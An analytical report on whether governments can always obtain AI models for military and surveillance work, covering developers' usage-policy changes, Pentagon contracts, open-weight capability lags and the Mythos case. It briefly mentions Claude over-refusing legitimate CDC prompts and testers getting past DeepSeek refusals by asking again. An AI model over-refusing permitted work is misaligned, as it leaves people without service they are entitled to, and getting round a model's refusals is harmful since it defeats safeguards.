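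If a supplier's model refuses a customer's prompts, we can classify the supplier by what it does when the customer complains. When Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked to fix the problem, so it was a willing supplier whose product was temporarily inadequate. A developer that leaves the refusals in place is refusing the use, even if its policy allows it.

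*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

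A developer may also sign a contract whose limits exclude very little. Suppose the interior ministry promises not to use a model for "unlawful mass surveillance", but its own lawyers decide what is lawful and the developer cannot see what the ministry does. The ministry can declare its programme lawful and read the messages without losing the contract. This developer counts as willing, even if it believes that it has refused.

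Outsiders often can't tell how much a limit excludes. OpenAI told The Intercept that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). But the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract amendment it released. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the developers' close involvement in military work casts doubt on their contractual limits. A limit on where a model runs is easier to check. OpenAI's cloud-only term, which Defense One describes, is meant to keep its models out of weapons that must work without a connection, but it would not stop a ministry from using them to sort messages in a data centre.

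When the terms are secret or vague, a range is better than a single number. If one firm is clearly willing and two others have signed limits that nobody outside can interpret, the ministry has between one and three willing suppliers.

Some suppliers are willing only until the public or their own staff find out about the work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after a damaging internal fight in 2018, and that AI companies may fear similar revolts now. A government that expects a leak shouldn't rely on such a firm being willing next year.

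A leak's effect depends partly on how long the government uses the model. A government may finish planning a raid before anyone learns which model it used. A surveillance programme that runs for years is more likely to leak, but the government also has more time to find a replacement. Maven, for example, continued after Google left. A leak does the most damage when it drives away several suppliers together. If a ministry has two willing suppliers and each has a 50% chance of leaving after a leak, the chance of losing both is 25% if they decide independently and 50% if they always make the same choice.

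### New firms and government-built models

The set of firms can also grow, because if every existing developer turns down a large contract, an entrepreneur can start a company to take it. Smack Technologies, whose co-founder is a former Marine special operator, raised $32 million to build what it calls a "frontier lab for national security". It trains its AI on combat-related data, and one of its two product lines is for remote battlefields. Its founders argue that general-purpose models are poor at military planning, so they may not have started the company in response to any developer's refusal.

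Such entrants do not have to match the best developers at everything. Sherman Williams, an investor in military start-ups, told Defense One that none of them would beat the large developers on reasoning tests. Many instead adapt open-source models for secure or disconnected settings, where he thinks a model "85% as capable" is better than one that troops can't reach. Given his investments, that figure is closer to promotion than measurement, but his argument fits the definition of adequacy, which depends on the job.

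A specialist firm may also be harder to dissuade. A military start-up has no civilian customers to offend and hires people who want to do the work. In the earlier example of a $200 million contract, a fourth supplier would have lost $10 million, because its share was $50 million and serving cost each firm $60 million. A start-up that bore none of that cost would keep the full $50 million, before paying for the product itself. Pressure that persuades a general-purpose developer to leave could therefore make room for a firm that is much less likely to refuse.

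Entry takes time, though, because a new firm has to build its product, find a sponsor and get security approval. Until then, the government may have no supplier. An adequate entrant that is two years away can't prevent denial this year, but it may limit how long the denial lasts.

A government could also build a model itself and become its own willing supplier. Wei and Shu's design for military systems allows for this by letting the state swap between outside and internal models. The government would then no longer need an outside developer's consent, although its own engineers could still refuse.

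Running a model on government machines is a much smaller step. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes Stanley saying the department was putting "multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments". The models were OpenAI's and xAI's. The government still needs the developer for the next version of a model it hosts. An open-weight model doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but its quality limits what the government can do with it.

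If the government trained a model from scratch, it wouldn't need any developer's model, but it would still need chips, data centres and skilled staff. If it couldn't produce these itself, it would depend on the firms and people who provide them. Chipmakers could then stop the project, but again only if every adequate chipmaker refused.

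## How the main AI developers came to accept military work

The Pentagon has had little need to train its own frontier model, because the main US developers made theirs available to it between January 2024 and July 2025. The policies they rewrote during that period are the best public evidence on whether some developer will usually be willing to supply the military.

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a usage policy can prohibit kinds of content, such as bomb-making instructions, and whole fields of work, such as warfare. The developers that came to accept military work kept their policies but prohibited much less of it.

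### OpenAI narrows a ban on warfare to a ban on weapons

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Read literally, this barred an army from using ChatGPT even to plan fuel deliveries. The new version barred users from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military or warfare.

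OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), and OpenAI said it had rewritten the document to make it clearer and more readable. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that day's update only as clearer and more specific to each service.

An army could now use ChatGPT to plan its fuel deliveries, but OpenAI still prohibited many other uses. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that nobody, including a military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) also lists communications surveillance as prohibited.

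Felix said OpenAI made the change because a broad principle such as "Don't harm others" is easy to remember, and because the company wanted to pursue national-security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason explains more of the change, since OpenAI could have written a clearer policy that still banned military use.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new text put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, and that a model that invents facts could still get civilians killed. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the wording was too vague to show how OpenAI would enforce it.

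Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, noticed that a ban on weapons still allows support for the operations around them. She thought it would be disingenuous to help run a command system and claim no part in the weapons it directs. Her point matters most for the supply of language models, because a military mainly wants them for support work such as summarising intelligence, drafting plans and writing code.

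The old ban may have been weaker than it looked, however. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. By the time of the change, US military staff already seemed to be using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

### Anthropic and Meta make exceptions for chosen customers

Anthropic kept its general policy in 2024 but wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected government agencies. Anthropic said the exceptions allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. An agency could use Claude to trace human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or warn of a coming military move while diplomats still had time to prevent it. It could not use Claude for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's scale of potential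 danger.

The company explained that its terms should fit the missions and legal powers of governments, which could use AI to serve their citizens and promote peace. In June 2025 it went further and announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security customers. These models would refuse less often when handling classified material.

Anthropic was prepared to allow more military use than its public pages suggested. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception and lists malicious cyber operations among the forbidden uses. The two texts may be compatible if "malicious" excludes lawful government attacks, but few readers of the public page would have guessed that.

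According to the same page, when choosing government customers Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. The interior ministry that wants to read private messages could be rejected for having too little oversight before anyone discussed the tool.

Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models and sets rules for their use in the licence. The licence barred military and warfare uses, but in November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US national-security agencies and their contractors. The ban remained for users without such permission. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, argued that democracies would gain if American open models outcompeted Chinese ones. Meta cannot switch off copies of Llama that others are running, so the change probably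 mattered most to law-abiding contractors, who now had permission to build on it.

### Google replaces a pledge with a balancing test

Google's staff had forced the company to make its original pledge. Kelleher (2018) recounts in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 against the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, and that dozens resigned the next month. In June, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It did not rule out the military as a customer, so Google could still, for example, sell the Pentagon an email system.

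Google's *AI Principles* still contained the list in 2024, but the company removed it on 4 February 2025. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, which promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In Google's *Responsible AI*, executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis added that the company would judge specific work by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its potential risks.

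Google had already applied that test in 2018 to technologies that posed a material risk of harm, but it had ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever their benefits. Under the 2025 text, Google can apply the test to a weapons project as it would to any other. The commitment to international law and human rights would still exclude a tool for committing war crimes, and separate product rules still forbid illegal use.

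One reason Manyika and Hassabis gave was that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology. Another was that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win with help from companies that shared their values.

EPIC, a US privacy group, called Google's change to its AI principles a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). A letter from Senator Markey's office objected that a commitment to pursue AI "responsibly" was too vague. Fortune (2025) carried a report that Google had posted the new principles weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. When asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old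 promises.

Employees have had less success since then. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) mentions protests by staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, against sales to the Israeli and US armed forces. But Google (2026) states in its latest responsibility report that the 2025 principles still guide its work.

### The Pentagon contracts of July 2025

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, for national-security missions. The Pentagon did not name the missions, but Doug Matty, then its chief digital and AI officer, spoke of tasks in the "warfighting domain"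 as well as intelligence and office systems.

xAI won its contract soon after an update caused its chatbot, Grok, to produce racist and antisemitic comments. A supplier evidently did not need an unblemished record to be acceptable to the customer.

In September 2026, The Intercept published over 400 pages of contract records that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the contracts, the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The prototypes later became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

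All four contracts also contain a clause that sets up a two-way exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. The Pentagon therefore expected the developers to help shape how the military used their products, as well as supply them. Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher who doubts the contractual limits, described the companies' engineers as working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

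Her description may be right, but the records are not enough to confirm or refute it. Many pages are heavily redacted, and a purpose as broad as "military advantage" could describe either a targeting system or a tool for ordering spare parts. Only one of the contracts released so far, OpenAI's, concerns work on a classified network.

The records show that all four companies agreed to help with war-related work in general. Anthropic signed on terms similar to the others', seven months before it broke with the Pentagon over two specific uses.

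### The limits that remain

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 and set out its position in much more detail that July. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that the company had drawn up with an outside expert, David Kris, after listening sessions with staff. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or official oversight, and high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, made without "appropriate human judgment".

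That last limit is looser than it may sound. OpenAI writes that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", and it does not exclude offensive operations or require a person to approve each action. People must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target and about where and how long a system may operate. On a plain reading, a weapon that selects its own targets within those bounds could comply, although OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of such systems. The company's rules excluded warfare in 2023 but now regulate how a military conducts it.

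OpenAI's stated reason for accepting military work is that decisions about government use of AI belong to accountable democratic institutions rather than "a small group of private actors". It also worries that democracies will go without AI while authoritarian states use it freely.

Customers without a special agreement face stricter rules. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) prohibited national-security and intelligence uses that OpenAI had not reviewed and approved, and automating high-stakes national-security decisions without human review. The version that took effect in November 2026 extends the approval requirement to law enforcement.

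Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the longest list of military prohibitions of the five policies in the table below. It forbids software for targeting, fire control and "battlefield management". But it lets Anthropic write different limits into a government's contract if the company judges the safeguards adequate. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers illegal activity and extremism, and leaves military projects to be weighed under the 2025 principles.

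Mistral, the leading French developer, has kept a ban on "military and warfare" that a military customer can easily avoid. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) does not apply to open models or to models run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. An army would normally want to run the model on its own machines. The company has contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, and earns 10 to 15% of its revenue from defence. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that choices about usage "are not our business", though he accepted responsibility for choosing customers.

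xAI's policy now appears under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to develop weapons of mass destruction or critically harm human life, but does not mention the military or conventional weapons. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports that the company accepted a standard under which the Pentagon may use its model for any purpose the department considers lawful.

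| Developer | What the published policy forbids | What a government can still obtain | Version and date read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing, buying or using weapons; unapproved national-security, intelligence or police work; mass domestic surveillance | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, within the principles of July 2026 | Effective 20 November 2026; read 4 December 2026 in a copy of 2 November |
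| Anthropic | Designing weapons; targeting and fire control; battlefield management; tracking people without consent; predictive policing | A contract with tailored limits, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | Read 4 December 2026 in a copy of 26 November |
| Google | Illegal activity; help for violent extremism or terrorism | Work whose benefits substantially outweigh the risks, consistent with international law and human rights | Last modified 17 December 2024; read in a copy of 16 August 2026 |
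| xAI (SpaceXSI) | Weapons of mass destruction; critical harm to human life; espionage and hacking; high-stakes automated decisions about people | For the Pentagon, any use it considers lawful | Effective 14 August 2026; read 4 December 2026 in a copy of 28 October |
| Mistral | Weapons development; military and warfare uses | Use outside the policy, on the customer's or a partner's infrastructure or with an open model | Effective 28 November 2025; read 4 December 2026 in a copy of 29 November 2025 |

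The middle columns can differ so much because a published policy mainly governs customers who accept the standard terms, and a ministry of defence negotiates its own. Mistral is one of the developers most willing to work with an army, though its list of prohibitions alone would make it look like one of the least willing.

### Why the developers changed course together

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed their rules on military work within 13 months. They may have acted independently, followed one another, or responded to the same pressures. The chance that every developer will one day refuse together depends on which explanation is correct.

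The four developers are unlikely to have relaxed their rules independently. If each had a one-in-five chance of doing so in any 13-month period, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would do so in the same period would be about 1 in 600. This somewhat overstates the case, because we picked these four for having changed their rules. Still, no comparable group of developers tightened its rules.

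Imitation is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI drew the first criticism, and Google changed its principles a year later, when military work by an AI company was less novel. Neither Anthropic nor Google mentioned a competitor's policy when explaining its own, but a company has little reason to advertise that it is following a rival.

Developers seem to copy each other's wording. Mistral's ban lists "weapons development" and "military and warfare" under activities with a high risk of physical harm, as OpenAI's old policy did. If Mistral took the clause from OpenAI, Mistral kept it for almost two years after OpenAI deleted it, while selling to armies in another way.

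On the available record, a common cause best explains why the main developers came to accept military work. By 2023 Pentagon officials were openly interested in large language models. That November, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, called AI a key part of the department's plans, though she warned that most products were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use two months later. The developers also came to share the argument that democracies should not fall behind authoritarian rivals in AI. Trump's return to office may have hastened Google's decision, but the other three had accepted military work by then.

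Many AI companies were probably interested in military customers before the new policies. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. He concluded that the industry already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but that the Pentagon's contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles. Bowne was serving in the US military, and executives who chose to talk to him may have been friendlier to it than those who did not. He also studied AI companies of all sizes, not just frontier developers. But if he was right, the new policies removed a barrier to work that much of the industry already wanted.

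A hypothetical example with five developers illustrates what the explanations imply. In nine years out of ten, the political climate favours military work and each developer has a 20% chance of refusing it. In the tenth year, after a scandal or a change of government, each has a 95% chance of refusing. Averaged over the ten years, a developer refuses 27.5% of the time.

If the developers refused at that average rate but decided independently, all five would refuse together only about 0.2% of the time. The shared climate raises the long-run figure to about 8%, but nearly all of that comes from the bad years. In a good year, the chance is about 0.03%. Campaigners would therefore do better to change the conditions, for instance through a law, than to win over one company at a time.

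The chance that all five developers refuse is higher still if they imitate one another. Suppose the first refuses 27.5% of the time, and each of the others copies the one before it 80% of the time and otherwise decides independently, with the same 27.5% chance of refusing. All five then refuse about 15% of the time. Either a prominent refusal or a prominent acceptance could spread through the industry this way, and in 2024 the first developer to move was relaxing its rules.

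After Anthropic broke with the Pentagon in early 2026, its competitors signed agreements instead of refusing too, although OpenAI adopted limits similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI claimed that several other leading developers generally shared its "red lines", and it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that OpenAI's contract would keep to those lines. If developers copied one another's limits, and the limits held in practice, they could jointly refuse a narrow use such as mass domestic surveillance while still competing for all other military work.

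A collective refusal would need the agreement of companies that have shown little interest in setting limits. xAI has let the Pentagon choose any lawful use, and Mistral leaves the choice to the armies it agrees to serve. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their bans, a government that can buy from xAI or Mistral still has a willing supplier.

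## How far behind the frontier a willing supplier can be

Buying from xAI or Mistral helps a government only if their models can do the job. That depends on how demanding the job is and how far the willing supplier trails the best developers.

Each use has a capability threshold, the lowest capability at which a model is good enough for it. A supplier's lag is how long its models trail the best available. Suppose a government wants a model for some use, and the best models first reach the threshold in January, but every leading developer refuses to supply one. The one willing supplier lags by a steady six months, so its models reach the threshold in July and the government goes ahead then.

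If the best models reach the threshold at time *t* and the willing supplier trails by a steady lag *L*, that supplier reaches it at *t* + *L*, so refusal by everyone ahead of it delays the use by at most *L*. The delay is shorter if the government wasn't ready to start at time *t*, or if the leaders served it for a while before refusing. If the willing supplier has already passed the threshold, a new refusal delays the government only for as long as it takes to switch suppliers.

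### A worked example

Researchers often rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Suppose the best models handle 16-hour tasks and this length doubles every four months. A supplier four months behind is one doubling behind, so its models handle 8-hour tasks. A supplier 12 months behind is three doublings behind, so its models handle 2-hour tasks.

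The interior ministry now wants a model that can trace a suspect's contacts through phone and bank records, a task that takes an analyst 8 hours. The best models have been able to do this for four months. The supplier that is 12 months behind has a model that can handle 2-hour tasks. That length doubles every four months, so the supplier will reach 8 hours in 8 months. If no one else is willing, the ministry starts a year later than it could have with the best model.

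| Willing supplier's lag | Tasks it handles today | Wait for 8-hour tasks | Wait for 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | None | 8 months |
| 4 months | 8 hours | None | 12 months |
| 8 months | 4 hours | 4 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 2 hours | 8 months | 20 months |

The example assumes that the lag stays constant. If the slowest supplier's task length doubled only every six months, it would need 12 months to reach 8-hour tasks and 30 months to reach 64-hour tasks. The best models would reach 64-hour tasks in 8 months, so the supplier's lag would have grown from 12 months to 22.

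It also assumes that the ministry has enough computing power to run the model as much as it needs. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes how Lyptus Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the cyber tasks the model could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus also estimated that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget added about as much as ten months of progress. A customer that can pay for more computing power may be able to make up part of a lag, though a weaker model might gain less from the extra tokens.

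The last assumption is that the success rate used in the benchmark is high enough for the ministry. A model may be rated as capable of 16-hour tasks if it completes half of them, but a 50% success rate is too low for deciding whom to arrest. Suppose that at the reliability the ministry needs, every model can handle only tasks a quarter as long. The best models then reach 8-hour tasks in 4 months, and the supplier 12 months behind reaches them in 16. The ministry waits longer in total, but the refusal still accounts for 12 months of the wait.

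### Fixed thresholds and contests

Suppose the ministry also wants to transcribe intercepted calls and sort them by topic. The threshold for this work is nearly fixed, because next year's calls will be about as hard to transcribe as this year's. Callers might raise it somewhat by switching to code words. But once a willing supplier's model is good enough, the ministry gains little from the better models that other developers refuse to supply.

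Test results show that a lagging model can match the leading ones on easier work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with leading US models. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into it.

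| Test | GLM-5.2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

A customer who needed only the mathematics would hardly notice that GLM-5.2 was behind, while one who wanted exploits would notice at once.

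A supplier behind the frontier may even be the better choice for easy work in bulk. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures rest on advertised prices and do not directly measure the cost of sorting messages. But with a difference that large, a ministry with millions of messages to read might choose the cheaper model even if no developer had refused.

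In a contest, however, the threshold rises with the opponent's ability. An attacker has to find a software flaw before the defender repairs it, and the defender may be using the best models. In the worked example, the models of a supplier four months behind always handle tasks half as long as the best models do, and those of a supplier 12 months behind always handle tasks an eighth as long. If an attacker needs models that handle tasks at least half as long as the defender's do, the first supplier is just good enough and the second never will be. If only the second were willing, refusal by the leading developers would leave the government at a lasting disadvantage instead of delaying it for a year.

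How much less capable a lagging supplier's models are depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag. Lyptus estimated that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. It also estimated that the length of task the leading models could handle doubled about every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long. If that length doubled only once a year, the same lag would mean open-weight models could handle tasks more than two-thirds as long.

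A state's opponent may not have the best models either. If two hostile neighbours both depend on the same open-weight model, neither has an AI advantage over the other, however far ahead the leading developers are.

Many cyber targets are also too poorly defended to resist much. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

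In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a more practical result, summarised in its *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An agency willing to attack people with out-of-date browsers can already do so without help from a leading developer.

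### How large the measured gaps are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. To measure the lag of open-weight models, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day's model, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Open-weight models were behind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

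The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its method tends to understate the gap, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

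Private benchmarks matter because a developer can tune a model to do well on public ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with US models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, some of them private, and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that testers who run open-weight models through outside hosting companies may get worse results than the models are capable of, which would overstate the gap.

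AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models had narrowed it. But AISI warns that they may not match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

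The Kimi K3 tests in July suggest the warning was justified. In 41 attempts at building an exploit, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it in an average of 20 of 41 attempts. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached between steps 28 and 29.

| Measurement (2026) | Capability | Lag of open-weight models |
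|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | Five fields (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July | Overall (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

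AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so their figures give an open-weight model's lag on the day it comes out. If the next one arrives three months later, a four-month lag will have grown to seven by then. Epoch's daily average in May includes the waits between releases. On any of these measurements, a government restricted to open-weight models would usually wait months for a capability, and seldom as long as a year.

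### What different governments can use

The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and a government outside the United States can use them. If every US developer refuses the interior ministry, the ministry can run GLM-5.3, as long as it has the hardware and the staff.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) favours open-weight models for governments because no supplier can withdraw them. He also claims that these models have reached the frontier, which the measurements contradict. He could defend the narrower claim that both open-weight models and the best closed ones are capable enough for many everyday tasks.

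The measured gaps may also exaggerate how much better off the ministry would be as an ordinary customer of a US developer. CAISI measured capability using versions of the US models with some safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on and may block the work the ministry wants. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any requests in ten exploit-building tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's testers, who got round this by asking again.

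A US official who wanted to put a Chinese model on a classified network would have a hard time getting it approved. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI's duties include studying security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that might come from using adversaries' AI, though this is not a ban. The American open-weight models in Epoch's data are weaker than the Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, with a wide margin of error, a level OpenAI's closed models had passed by January 2025. The Pentagon has cleared the open-source startup Reflection, but that doesn't mean Reflection has a competitive model.

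US agencies instead have a choice of closed American models. The table shows how some of the developers stood on Epoch's index at the end of May 2026.

| Developer | Model and release date | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
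| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight), April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 144.4 to 154.3 |

The top four are too close together on the index to rank with confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had first passed Muse Spark's score in February, so Meta was about two months behind. Grok 4 was roughly level with OpenAI's best model when it came out, but we can't infer from its score where xAI stood a year later. Epoch lists the August 2025 version of Mistral Medium without a score, which makes Mistral's lag harder to judge.

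The Pentagon's willing suppliers were therefore hardly behind. OpenAI and Google had both agreed to classified work by May, and OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic on this index. If a general index measured everything that mattered to the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal could have delayed it only for as long as it took to change suppliers.

### The government's interest in Mythos

A model can have a large lead in one skill that a general index doesn't show. In April 2026 Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. AISI counted the model's gain in cyber ability among the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023. By then the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its work, and the president had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

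Officials wanted the model anyway. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House was in talks with Anthropic about using Mythos Preview across the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already using it. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) repeated the report but could not immediately verify it. In early May, Financial Express mentioned reports that the White House was considering guidance to let agencies bypass Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

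Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, drew the same distinction in CNBC interviews quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch flaws in software.

The reported uses soon went beyond patching. In *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, Ferreira (2026) relayed a claim that the NSA was also using Mythos for attacks and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. In *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported that other agencies were eager to use the model but had heard nothing from the White House about whether they could.

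Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and the claims about offensive operations are the least certain. But Michael spoke on the record, and MeriTalk reports that the federal judge who ruled for Anthropic in August cited the government's continuing talks about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage by the company.

CAISI's scores suggest that officials who saw no equal to Mythos were right about some cyber work but perhaps wrong about the rest. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5, the nearest American alternative, at building exploits. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. An agency that already had GPT-5.5 would have gained a great deal from Mythos for building exploits, but possibly nothing for other kinds of hacking.

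The case is a counter-example to the premise that a willing supplier will be good enough, but it is not an example of a successful refusal, because Anthropic was ready to supply Mythos for cyber defence at least and the obstacles came from the government's own ban. The case shows how far officials will go to get a model when they see no substitute. If Anthropic had refused the cyber defence work, the government would have had to accept a weaker tool until another developer caught up.

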